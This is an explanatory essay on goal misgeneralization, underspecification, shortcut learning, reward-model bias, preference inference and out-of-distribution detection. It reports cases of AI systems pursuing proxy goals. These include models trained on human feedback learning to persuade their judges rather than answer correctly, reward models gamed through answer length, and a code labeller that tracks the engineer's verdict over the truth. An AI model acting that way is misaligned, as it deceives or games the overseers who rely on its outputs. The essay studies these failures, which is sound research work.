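# How far an AI can correct a wrong objective without understanding its domain

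## What it means to correct a wrong objective without understanding

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained machine learning system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. It arises because a system learns its objective from examples or rewards, which usually fit more than one objective. Designers can try to prevent the failure by training the system differently. The system might also correct itself by using the data it already has to find the error in its objective. It is still unsettled how much of that correction is a matter of statistics and how much requires understanding what the data are about.

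The standard example comes from CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's behaviour so that it earns more reward. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points and ends the round, and nothing else earns points. In the 100,000 training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent with the coin in random places that it could reach. The agent still played competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

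The *intended objective* is what the designers want the system to achieve, whether or not they can write it down. In CoinRun, it is to get the coin. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in that matches the intended objective in training but may diverge from it later. Reaching the right-hand end of the level is a proxy for getting the coin. Moving the coin causes a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it now encounters. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a system in new situations competently pursues an objective that matched the intended one only in training.

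An agent that fails this way still acts competently, unlike one that has simply broken down. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) shows both failures in one agent, which had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. During training an expert bot visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot skilfully and repeatedly lost points. It kept following even though its past reward was among its inputs. An agent able to correct itself would have taken the first penalty as a sign that following no longer earned reward, and would have started to explore.

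The reward was right in both games, but designers can also get it wrong, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls goal misspecification. It cites an experiment in which AI systems trained on human feedback got better at persuading the people who judged their answers, but did not answer correctly more often. The two failures have different origins, but they pose the same problem to a self-correcting system whenever the flaw in the reward stays hidden until the situation changes. The system then has an objective that fits everything in its training but differs from the one its designers intended.

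The direct fix is more varied training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a simulated mouse that should find cheese and has nearly always found it in one corner of a maze. The researchers call a maze non-distinguishing if every best way of pursuing the corner is also a best way of pursuing the cheese. Training on such mazes never discourages the mouse from pursuing the corner, however many it solves. The researchers therefore let an adversary pick the mazes in which the mouse falls furthest short of the best attainable score. For a mouse that ignores the cheese, those are the mazes with the cheese somewhere else. They prove that a policy which nearly minimises this worst shortfall stays close to optimal across all the mazes the adversary can pick. In their experiments, such training reduced misgeneralization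 without eliminating it. But the method assumes that designers can train the mouse in mazes that distinguish the cheese from the corner, and that the reward is reliable there. The information the mouse lacks therefore comes from outside it. A system already deployed in a situation that nobody prepared it for has neither such training nor a reliable reward to learn from.

### An AI that means well and knows only its data

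In *If I were a well-intentioned AI* (2020), a series of four essays, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines being an AI that has a proxy objective, knows it is a proxy, and wants to serve the intended objective behind it. He asks what such an AI could do on its own, given that it lacks information about what people want. Armstrong admits that he is heavily anthropomorphizing the AI, and that he has to check whether he is slipping his own knowledge of human values into the example. The thought experiment is still useful because it assumes the AI is well motivated, so any remaining failure comes from ignorance.

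He first treats a label or a reward as evidence about the goal rather than as the goal itself. He takes the idea from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which describes reward functions as "merely observations about what the designer actually wants". In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She has only grass and dirt in mind, so her reward has no sensible value for lava. If the robot later comes to lava and takes the reward literally, it may drive straight in. A robot that treats the reward as evidence can reason that, on ground without lava, a reward that punishes lava would have produced the same driving as one that ignores it. It therefore has no reason to conclude from Alice's reward that she doesn't mind it driving into lava.

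Armstrong applies this to image classifiers. He treats the labelled pictures as examples of the intended category, selected by somebody in a particular setting, rather than as its definition. His test case comes from *Inceptionism*, in which Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) examined what image networks at Google had learned. They started from random noise and gradually altered it to raise the network's score for a given class, while keeping the picture's statistics close to those of natural images. The pictures produced for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The researchers suggested that the network might never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

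Armstrong's AI would look for features that could distinguish dumbbells from the other classes, rather than check whether a new image resembles its dumbbell pictures. It would find at least two, which Armstrong calls "metal with knobs" and "flexed arms", and would split the dumbbell class in two. A photograph of a bare flexed arm then scores high on one half and low on the other, and the AI treats this mismatch as a warning. If it can only choose between dumbbells and spaceships, it picks dumbbell and adds a flag. If it has a "don't know" option, it uses that. If it can question its programmers, it asks which of the two halves they meant.

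Up to that question, the AI has used only *statistical signals*, which are evidence it computes from patterns in data or model outputs without any account of what the patterns refer to. A person has to answer the question.

The method fails on Armstrong's other example, a photograph of a panda that a classifier takes for a gibbon after someone has added faint noise to it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a fast way to make such pictures. They computed which direction of change in each pixel would raise the network's error, then moved every pixel in that direction by a tiny fixed amount, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. People cannot see the difference, but the network's answer changes because the steps add up. If a unit sums *n* inputs with weights of average size *m*, then moving each input by ε in the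 worst direction moves the sum by ε*mn*, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single change exceeds ε. The error does not show in the network's confidence either. On handwritten digits, with a larger ε that still left the digits legible, one network misread 89.4% of the altered images at an average confidence of 97.6%.

Armstrong says the AI is stuck here because it lacks information. It can detect that the picture has a pattern of small changes unlike those in other images, but it cannot conclude that the picture is not a gibbon, because it does not know what people see. People might notice the small changes and use "gibbon" to mean exactly such images. More knowledge of human categories would help. For example, the AI could learn which differences people disregard from a set of images that people consider practically identical, or from earlier cases of tampering that people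 recognised as tampering.

A reader who commented on the essay thought that Armstrong had given his imagined AI his own human knowledge well before the panda. Instead of splitting its dumbbell pictures into metal and arm, an AI might split them into "hand holding metal handle", knobs and forearm, or into some mixture of hundreds of edge detectors. To reach the human split, it needs a concept of objects and their typical sizes. It may also need to understand that one object can hide part of another, and that a flat picture shows a space with depth.

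He replied that he had chosen the two names for human readers. His point was about detection, which requires only that the image differ in ways the AI can register. The commenter answered that an AI can detect what people would want it to detect only if its idea of normal variation resembles theirs, and that adversarial examples exploit the mismatch between the two.

Armstrong's reply explains the alarm but little of what the AI does next. The AI can raise an alarm at a bare arm without having a concept of an arm. But in his story it also turns the alarm into a question for its programmers, and they couldn't usefully answer a question about edge detectors 40 to 312.

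### What counts as understanding the domain

"Understanding" can mean several things here, and the argument is easier to follow if we separate three levels. The lowest is knowing which features occur together. The dumbbell classifier has learned that arms go with dumbbells, and the CoinRun agent has learned that points go with the right-hand end.

Knowing what causes what is a step up. A system that knows this can predict that a dumbbell is still a dumbbell after the arm lets go of it, or that the points move when the coin moves. A record of what occurred together is not enough on its own to predict the effects of such changes, including changes that never happened in training.

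The highest step is knowing which things the objective refers to. A system might know how muscles, arms and weights act on one another and still not know which of them people call a dumbbell. A *semantic world-model* combines this knowledge with causal knowledge. Its variables stand for the things the objective refers to, and it predicts what happens when they change.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows why knowing causes does not settle what an objective refers to. It builds on a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which says that an agent that acts well under every shift in its environment must have learned the environment's true causal structure. That theorem takes the agent's goal as fixed, whereas Friedl and colleagues let it vary. They call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if exactly the same policies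 are optimal for both under every distribution available for training. Suppose the environment is ambiguous between the intended objective and a rival, and the training method does not distinguish among agents that perform optimally in training. If, somewhere outside training, every policy that is best for the rival does very badly by the intended objective, the method may produce an agent that competently pursues the rival there, even if its causal model is accurate.

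Their example is an agent that learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's verdicts. Even if every verdict in training is right, "what is correct" and "what the engineer would say" fit the verdicts equally well. The two give different labels for code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to notice. An agent could understand both the code and the engineer perfectly and still label code by what the engineer would say rather than by whether it is correct.

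This proof shows that the failure can happen, but not how often it does. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and may favour the intended one. The proof also assumes, in the agent's favour, that agent and developers divide the world into the same variables and that each question names one of them unambiguously, which Friedl and colleagues list among their limitations. An AI without human concepts could not rely on this assumption. Even shared concepts may stop fitting when a system's description of the world changes, a breakdown that Armstrong later called model splintering. He calls the skill needed to handle it concept extrapolation. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, gives the examples of extending "mass" to a world that turns out to obey special relativity, and "hot dog" to a new combination of sausage and bread.

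### Noticing, proposing, choosing, acting

Correcting an objective involves four tasks: noticing that something is wrong, proposing alternative objectives, choosing among them, and acting in the meantime. These tasks may require different amounts of understanding. An example from Armstrong's *If I were a well-intentioned AI... II* (2020) includes all four. An AI has learned to go through a maze to a red door. The door was the only red object in the maze, and the episode ended each time the AI reached it. Now the AI is in a maze where the only door is blue and the only red object is a window.

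Noticing the change is a case of *out-of-distribution detection*, deciding whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. A system that has seen only red doors can easily detect a blue one. Proposing alternative objectives is harder. Armstrong lists three that fit the training: reach a red door, reach any door, or reach any red object. Because the episodes ended on arrival, the AI also never learned whether the reward was for reaching the spot or for staying there, so each objective has a variant that rewards every turn spent beside the target, making six in total. The list is this short because a person wrote it using human categories like "door" and "object", and the commenter's complaint about metal and arms applies more strongly here than it did to detection.

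The training data can't settle which candidate objective is correct. Armstrong's AI can give each candidate a probability, and he considers the "staying" versions less likely, but no training episode separated doors from red things. The remaining step is *disambiguation*, which means selecting one candidate using information that the training data lacked. The AI might ask for another training example with different specifications. It would give something up to get the answer, and how much depends on the probabilities of the remaining objectives.

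The AI has to act before an answer comes. It drops the red-door objectives, because this maze has no red door, and visits both the blue door and the red window in an order that depends on the layout and the probabilities. If the episode still hasn't ended, every "reaching" objective is either fulfilled or mistaken, and only the "staying" ones matter. The AI then stays permanently beside the door or the window, whichever is more likely to be the right target. It has done reasonably well on several objectives without knowing which is right. This works because the two visits are compatible and an unnecessary walk to a window does little harm. If one of the candidate objectives called for something irreversible, trying them in turn could cause the damage the AI was hoping to avoid.

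## Why training data leave several objectives standing

In Armstrong's maze, no number of further mazes with red doors would have told the AI whether it should look for doors or for red things. The same limit holds for any system that learns from examples. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give it an exact form. Call the source of the training examples *p*, and let the risk *L*(*f*) of a function *f* be its average error on examples from *p*. The *ε-optimal set* contains every function available to the learner whose risk is at most some small number ε:

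*F*(ε) = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ ε }

Their example is a classifier that learns from pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. The set includes both a function that classifies by the animal and one that classifies by the background, because neither makes mistakes on these pictures.

Engineers usually check a trained system on held-out data, which are examples from the same source that weren't used in training. No amount of held-out data can separate these two classifiers. Suppose each errs on at most a share ε of the pictures from *p*. Wherever their answers differ, at least one is wrong, so they differ on at most 2ε of the pictures. If ε is 0.1%, that is at most two pictures in a thousand, and if ε is zero, it is none. A picture of a cow in a desert would distinguish them, but the source doesn't contain one. *Underspecification* means that several different functions or objectives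 fit the training data equally well.

If ε is above zero, a slightly better score on held-out data is no evidence that a function is the intended one. Grass can be easier to recognise than a half-hidden cow, so the background classifier could well score higher.

Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of evidence on the odds between two hypotheses, makes the same point about CoinRun. Take "the goal is to get the coin" and "the goal is to go right" as the hypotheses, and the rewards in the training levels as the evidence. Then

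posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio for level 1) × (likelihood ratio for level 2) × …

where each likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed reward if the goal is the coin, divided by its probability if the goal is to go right. The coin was at the right-hand end in every training level, so both hypotheses predict the same reward and every ratio is 1. A product of 100,000 ones is still 1. A learner that started at nine to one in favour of "go right" would end there too.

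A single level with the coin in the middle changes this. If the agent earns 10 points when it touches the coin halfway through, and there is a 1% chance that the reward was recorded wrongly, the level favors the coin by a likelihood ratio of 99 to 1. Odds of nine to one for "go right" then become eleven to one for the coin.

Reinforcement learning doesn't calculate such odds, but it has no more evidence than a calculation with Bayes' rule would. The data alone therefore can't determine which goal the agent learns. The goal also depends on *inductive bias*, the term researchers use for everything about the network's design and training procedure that makes some solutions easier to reach than others. Inductive bias plays the same role as the prior odds in Bayes' rule.

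### Which solution a network learns

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested image networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. The networks did well on scans from hospitals they had trained on but surprisingly badly on scans from a new one. They had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token on its scans. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so recognising the hospital gave a fairly good prediction without much knowledge of pneumonia.

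That account of the X-ray networks comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which collects many such failures and argues that they have a common cause. A *shortcut* is an easily learned feature that predicts the label in training but is not what the label means. In a small demonstration, a network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than chance once shape and location were no longer linked. At least three rules fit the training pictures: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. The network had learned location. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere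 in the picture, could not have taken this shortcut, because its design makes location hard to use. So the architecture, not the training pictures, determined which rule the network learned.

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks learn whatever is easiest. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made this testable in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* by defining a feature as simpler if a boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes using that feature alone. They made 50,000 training images, each with a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image. Four kinds of network reached 100% accuracy, and all four used only the digit. Randomly swapping the photographs did not change their answers, but randomly swapping the digits made the answers unrelated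 to the correct class. A network trained on the cars and trucks alone reached 95.4% accuracy, so the photographs were not too hard to learn.

The networks showed the same preference when the simple feature was less predictive. In another dataset, the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of the complex features could give 100%. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95%, although they reached 100% once the researchers removed it. Simplicity bias can thus reduce accuracy even on ordinary test data. These datasets are artificial, and the researchers deliberately built in the gap in simplicity, so the results show how strong the bias can be but not its usual strength.

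Later that year D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that chance also plays a part. They trained one image network 50 times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and changed only the random seed, which sets the random choices in training. The 50 copies scored almost the same on ordinary test photographs, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs the average fell to 19.7%, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times as much. A copy's score on ordinary photographs poorly predicted its score on pixelated ones. They found similar spreads in systems that read retinal scans, skin photographs, text and patient records.

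D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a similar-looking failure. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, so a classifier needs the ink to get the best possible training score. A classifier that ignores the ink scores worse and, for small ε, drops out of the ε-optimal set, so the training data count against the intended function rather than leaving it undecided.

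In CoinRun, a single agent learned two different objectives. The agent has a "critic", which estimates how much reward a situation will lead to, and an "actor", which learns to make moves that the critic rates highly. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high estimates near the end of the level, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then made the wall at the end permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, but the actor walked through it and kept going right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. The critic had learned to value reaching the wall and the actor had learned to move right, instead of either learning to pursue the coin.

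### Shortcuts in current models

Larger models and more data have not removed the problem. *Shortcut Learning* argued in 2020 that even very large datasets contain systematic biases. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) examines 194 publicly available models from 16 families that relate images to text. It concludes that scale alone does not stop them from relying on backgrounds, co-occurring objects and similar cues.

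Reward models matter more here, because they stand in for an objective. A reward model is a network that learns from people's choices between answers and then scores the answers of a language model in training. Longer answers are often better, so a reward model can learn to reward length itself, and many language models have become wordy as a result. The direction of this bias is hard to predict, though. In the mathematical tests of *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), standard reward models gave longer answers lower scores.

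Penalising one shortcut can shift training to another feature that the reward model favours. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters and deducted reward for every hundred tokens in an answer. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident. Accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions and stayed the same on a multiple-choice test. Without the penalty, neither the overconfidence nor the drop in accuracy occurred.

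Lamparth and colleagues also prove that ordinary checks can miss a failed repair. Developers test a repaired reward model on an audit set, which is a fixed set of answers. A successful repair, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection can all give identical scores on that set, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer in it. The difference shows only in answers that the language model writes after training on the repaired reward, which the audit set doesn't contain. Testing on those new answers, while measuring several features besides length, is enough to tell the outcomes apart. The researchers looked at 30 published repairs and found this evidence for none of them. Their experiment is small, but the proof doesn't depend on the size of the model.

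### Wants and abilities

In all these cases, the right extra example would settle the question. But no example of behaviour removes a deeper ambiguity, which affects any AI that tries to work out what people want by watching them. This approach, called inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function from what somebody does. People make mistakes, so what they do depends both on what they want and on how well they pursue it.

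Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, separate what a person values from how the person chooses actions. A person's policy π lists what the person does in every situation. A reward function *R* gives a value to each action in each situation. A planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's rationality, biases and blunders. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits the person if *p*(*R*) = π. The observer in their model already knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so watching the person further would add no information.

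Every reward function fits some planner. It is enough to choose the planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives. Armstrong and Mindermann then build three pairs that fit any person at all:

- The planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero everywhere. This person wants nothing and acts from habit.
- The greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else. This person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
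- The anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that same reward function. This person gets everything wrong.

The last of these can be constructed from any pair, including the correct one. The opposite of a planner *p* is the planner −*p*, defined by (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*), so (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π. If a person wants *R* and pursues it with ordinary human competence, their behaviour fits equally well with someone who wants −*R* and is correspondingly bad at getting it.

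In their poker example, Alice holds a full house and only one unlikely hand would let Bob beat her, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out the odds from the cards. Or perhaps she is fond of Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has judged from his manner that he will. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this hand, and both lead her to call.

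Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do, doesn't identify the correct pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits yields π and takes very little code, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than π. The three pairs above come from π by adding a line or two of code, so they are close to the minimum, and a preference for simplicity favours them. The negated pair differs from the correct one by two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to choose between those either.

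The result has two weaknesses. Program length depends on the programming language, and the argument needs one in which operations like "take the negative" are short. The claim that the correct pair is much more complex than the three artificial ones is also a conjecture, supported by examples but not proved. One example is anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to affect what people will pay. A correct planner would have to include the size of this effect for each kind of goods, and it is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. The argument about the negated pair doesn't depend on this conjecture, and that pair is the most dangerous, because an AI that adopted it would consistently work against the person.

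### What an assumption about people buys

People constantly infer each other's wishes and mostly agree. The usual reply to the Occam's razor result is therefore that a modest assumption about human rationality must be enough to remove most of the ambiguity, and that richer data can remove more. Armstrong and Mindermann also hope so. They call such assumptions "normative" and expect that a few of them, with enough data, would let a system infer the rest.

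In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which reward functions would produce the same data, so that a learner could not tell them apart even with unlimited data and exact knowledge of how a person turns rewards into choices.

Demonstrations by someone who usually picks the better action, and who errs more often when the options are close in value, leave the objective open in two ways. One is potential shaping, which assigns every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*) and adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for each move from *s* to *s*′, where γ is the person's discount factor for later rewards. Along any route, the discounted additions cancel except at the two ends, so the best course of action stays the same and this ambiguity does no harm.

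The other freedom concerns actions with uncertain results. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability. A reward of 10 for A and 0 for B averages 5, and so does a reward of −90 for A and 100 for B, so a demonstrator would behave identically under both. If the learned reward is then used in an environment where the action always leads to A, the action earns 10 under the first reward function and −90 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the new environment responds differently to an action, then for any value, some reward function fits all the old data and gives the action that value. So even a learner that knows exactly how its demonstrator chooses may have the wrong objective after a distribution shift.

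Comparisons do better. Suppose people repeatedly choose between two short stretches of behaviour, A and B, with total rewards *G*(A) and *G*(B), and the probability that they choose B is

exp(β*G*(B)) / (exp(β*G*(A)) + exp(β*G*(B)))

where a larger β means fewer errors. The logarithm of the odds for B is then β(*G*(B) − *G*(A)). If people choose B 73% of the time, its total exceeds that of A by about 1/β. With enough comparisons of this kind, including very short stretches, the learner can recover the reward for every move that is possible in the environment. Oddly, a judge who never erred would reveal less, because perfect choices give only the order of the options and not the distances between them. Combining sources whose ambiguities differ also narrows the range of candidates.

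This strongly supports the reply, but only if human errors follow the formula's curve. That is a claim about psychology, and Skalse and colleagues concede that real people rarely match it. A system that used the formula would mistake the effect of anchoring for a real change in what people want. Observing more choices wouldn't reveal the mistake because, as Armstrong and Mindermann argue, a wrong planner can fit all of them if paired with a suitably wrong reward. Testing the planner requires cases in which somebody already knows what the person wanted.

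Looking inside the decision-maker doesn't avoid this problem. If Alice were a program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates the odds from her cards or from Bob's behaviour. But as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, that helps only if the variable named for Bob's behaviour stands for Bob's behaviour. A semantic world-model has to contain the same link between symbols and things.

The amount of knowledge needed depends on which rewards have to be ruled out. To rule out the negated reward, a designer only has to assume that people get what they want more often than they would if they tried to avoid it. That assumption can be written in one line, without a theory of anchoring. The Occam's razor result therefore proves that the assumption has to come from outside the record of behaviour, but not that a self-correcting AI needs a detailed understanding of people. Distinguishing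 between more similar rewards takes more detailed assumptions, which increasingly resemble a model of human beings.

### Varying the right thing

For failures like the one in CoinRun, designers can supply the missing evidence by changing the training levels. Langosco and colleagues trained further agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. With just 2% of such levels, the agents went for the coin far more often in testing, and with more they did better still. The original 100,000 levels already varied in layout, obstacles and enemies, which taught the agent to cope with new levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end.

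A small share of training examples that distinguish the objectives doesn't always suffice. In a maze game where the cheese was in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues let it appear anywhere in a region around the corner and gradually enlarged that region. The agent kept using the location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

A theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues connects this to the ε-optimal set. If returns are scaled from 0 to 1 and the proxy and the intended goal require different behaviour in a share α of training levels, an agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most α on average. If training stops within ε of the best possible return, that agent is still an acceptable result when α is no larger than ε. Rare counterexamples can therefore rule out the proxy only if training gets within less than α of the best possible return.

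Somebody also has to know what to vary. A person will think to move the coin only if they distinguish it from the wall and suspect that the agent might not. The adversary used by Abdel Sadek and colleagues doesn't need to be told the proxy, but it can only pick mazes that the level generator can produce, and a person decided to make the cheese's position adjustable.

Outside games there is no level generator, and the knowledge required is more specific. Lee and colleagues cite a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin chest drain to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain and then do worse on untreated patients, who still need a diagnosis. Changing the brightness or angle of the images does not remove the drain from them. Someone who knows that the drain comes after the diagnosis would collect images of untreated patients.

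Sometimes designers must already know the right objective to produce training data that single it out. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Further training with both objects present would remove the ambiguity, but somebody would first have to decide whether to reward the line or the colour yellow, and the original mazes provide no evidence for either choice.

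## Comparing new situations with the training data

Designers cannot vary everything in advance, so a deployed system will eventually meet a choice that its training left open, like the one between the red line and the yellow gem. It first has to notice that its training left the choice open. Of the four tasks in correcting an objective, noticing looks the easiest to do with statistics alone, because it seems to require only comparing new data with old.

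### Scores and thresholds

Most out-of-distribution detectors give each input a score and compare it with a threshold. Designers usually set the threshold using familiar data, for example so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, and the detector flags any input that scores lower. *YRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that can hand control to an expert, runs an agent 64 times in its training environment and uses the range of confidence scores to find a threshold.

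The simplest score is a classifier's own confidence. A network that sorts inputs into *K* classes ends in *K* numbers *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The *maximum softmax probability* is the largest of these:

*s*(*x*) = max over classes *c* of exp(*z*_c) / (exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₖ))

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed using the probability a network assigns to its answer to detect unfamiliar inputs, as a starting point for better methods. They warned against treating this probability as a direct measure of confidence, because a network trained on handwritten digits assigned an average probability of 91% to its answers for random noise. But it usually assigned even higher probabilities to its answers for real digits, and a detector needs only that difference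 to separate the two.

Researchers usually measure that difference by the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of new inputs a detector catches against the share of familiar inputs it wrongly flags, at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen new one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector tends to rate new inputs as more familiar than the familiar ones.

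Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 0.90 for distinguishing digits from random noise. The AUROC was lower when the new data resembled the training data. They tested whether the confidence of a network that labels parts of speech in newspaper text would reveal other kinds of text. The AUROC was 0.80 for tweets but only 0.61 for blog posts, whose style is closer to that of newspapers.

A network's internal features can give a better score than its final answer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the layer just before the output, which describes each input *x* by a list of numbers *f*(*x*). They averaged these lists over the training examples of each class *c* to get a class centre μ_c. They also computed a covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how much the features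 usually vary around the centres and how they vary together. The score is the negative of the squared *Mahalanobis distance* to the nearest centre:

*M*(*x*) = max over *c* of −(*f*(*x*) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ scales distance by the usual spread. With a single feature of standard deviation σ, the formula reduces to −((*f*(*x*) − μ_c)/σ)², so a deviation of 3 matters little if the feature typically varies by 5 and a lot if it typically varies by 0.1.

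They tested this on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with photographs of house numbers as the new data. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar pictures, maximum softmax probability caught 32% of the house numbers and the Mahalanobis score caught 55%. The Mahalanobis score caught 96% when they combined scores from several layers and slightly adjusted each picture beforehand. The method also caught most pictures altered to fool the network, including about 96% for one kind of attack. It would therefore warn Armstrong's AI about the panda, but it would not supply the right label.

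### Separating the background

A detector can also model the data directly, without a classifier. A generative model learns how probable each possible input is, and the detector flags inputs to which the model gives a low probability, or likelihood. This method can fail badly, even though it looks like the most natural way to check whether an input resembles the training data.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a generative model on small greyscale pictures of clothing and then showed it handwritten digits. The AUROC was 0.089, which means that when a digit was paired with a garment, the model gave the digit the higher likelihood about nine times out of ten. They traced this to the black background. Black pixels are easy to predict, and a picture's likelihood rose with its share of black pixels (correlation 0.85).

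Their remedy treats an input as a background part *x*_B and a "semantic" part *x*_S that are independent of each other, so that *p*(*x*) = *p*(*x*_B) *p*(*x*_S). They trained a second model *p*₀ on copies of the training data in which they had randomly overwritten some of the pixels, typically 10% to 20%. The overwriting destroys shapes but roughly preserves the overall statistics. The new score is the log likelihood ratio:

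LLR(*x*) = log *p*(*x*) − log *p*₀(*x*) ≈ log *p*(*x*_S) − log *p*₀(*x*_S)

If both models capture the background equally well, it cancels out. For clothing against digits, the AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994.

The gain was smaller on a more realistic problem. Ren and colleagues trained a model on short pieces of DNA from ten classes of bacteria and tested it on 60 classes that biologists discovered later. Likelihood alone gave an AUROC of 0.626, partly because it depended on the proportion of letters that were G or C, which varies widely among bacteria. The ratio raised the AUROC to 0.755, the best result of any method they tried. Even so, when a piece of DNA from a new class was paired with one from a known class, the new one scored as more familiar about a quarter of the time.

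"Semantic" here refers only to what random overwriting destroys. For clothing, that is the shape, which is also what people mean by "shirt" or "bag". The method has no model of shirts, and the two match because of how a person chose to corrupt the data. If a change of lighting or camera mattered, the ratio could cancel it along with the background.

### What the scores measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scores will not solve the problem. A feature-based score measures whether an input's features are unusual, and a confidence score measures whether the classifier is uncertain which label to choose. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different source than the training data, and training on only one source does not require a classifier to learn the difference.

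One network learned to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. It was then shown dogs, which people would easily tell apart from the other three. The Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had never required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped almost entirely.

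The same thing happens in larger networks. Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and, for each one, trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and new pictures, with the correct answers supplied. They called this classifier an oracle. No real detector has those answers, so the oracle's performance estimates the best that any score based on these features could achieve. On the harder sets of new pictures, even the oracle could not separate new from familiar cleanly. A nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses, so the estimate isn't a strict upper limit.

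A further experiment used the new pictures to reduce each network's features to a smaller set of directions that suited the comparison. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions that helped detect one set of new pictures made other sets harder to detect. The network's features often contained the information needed to detect the novelty, but the detector could not use it unless the kind of novelty was already known.

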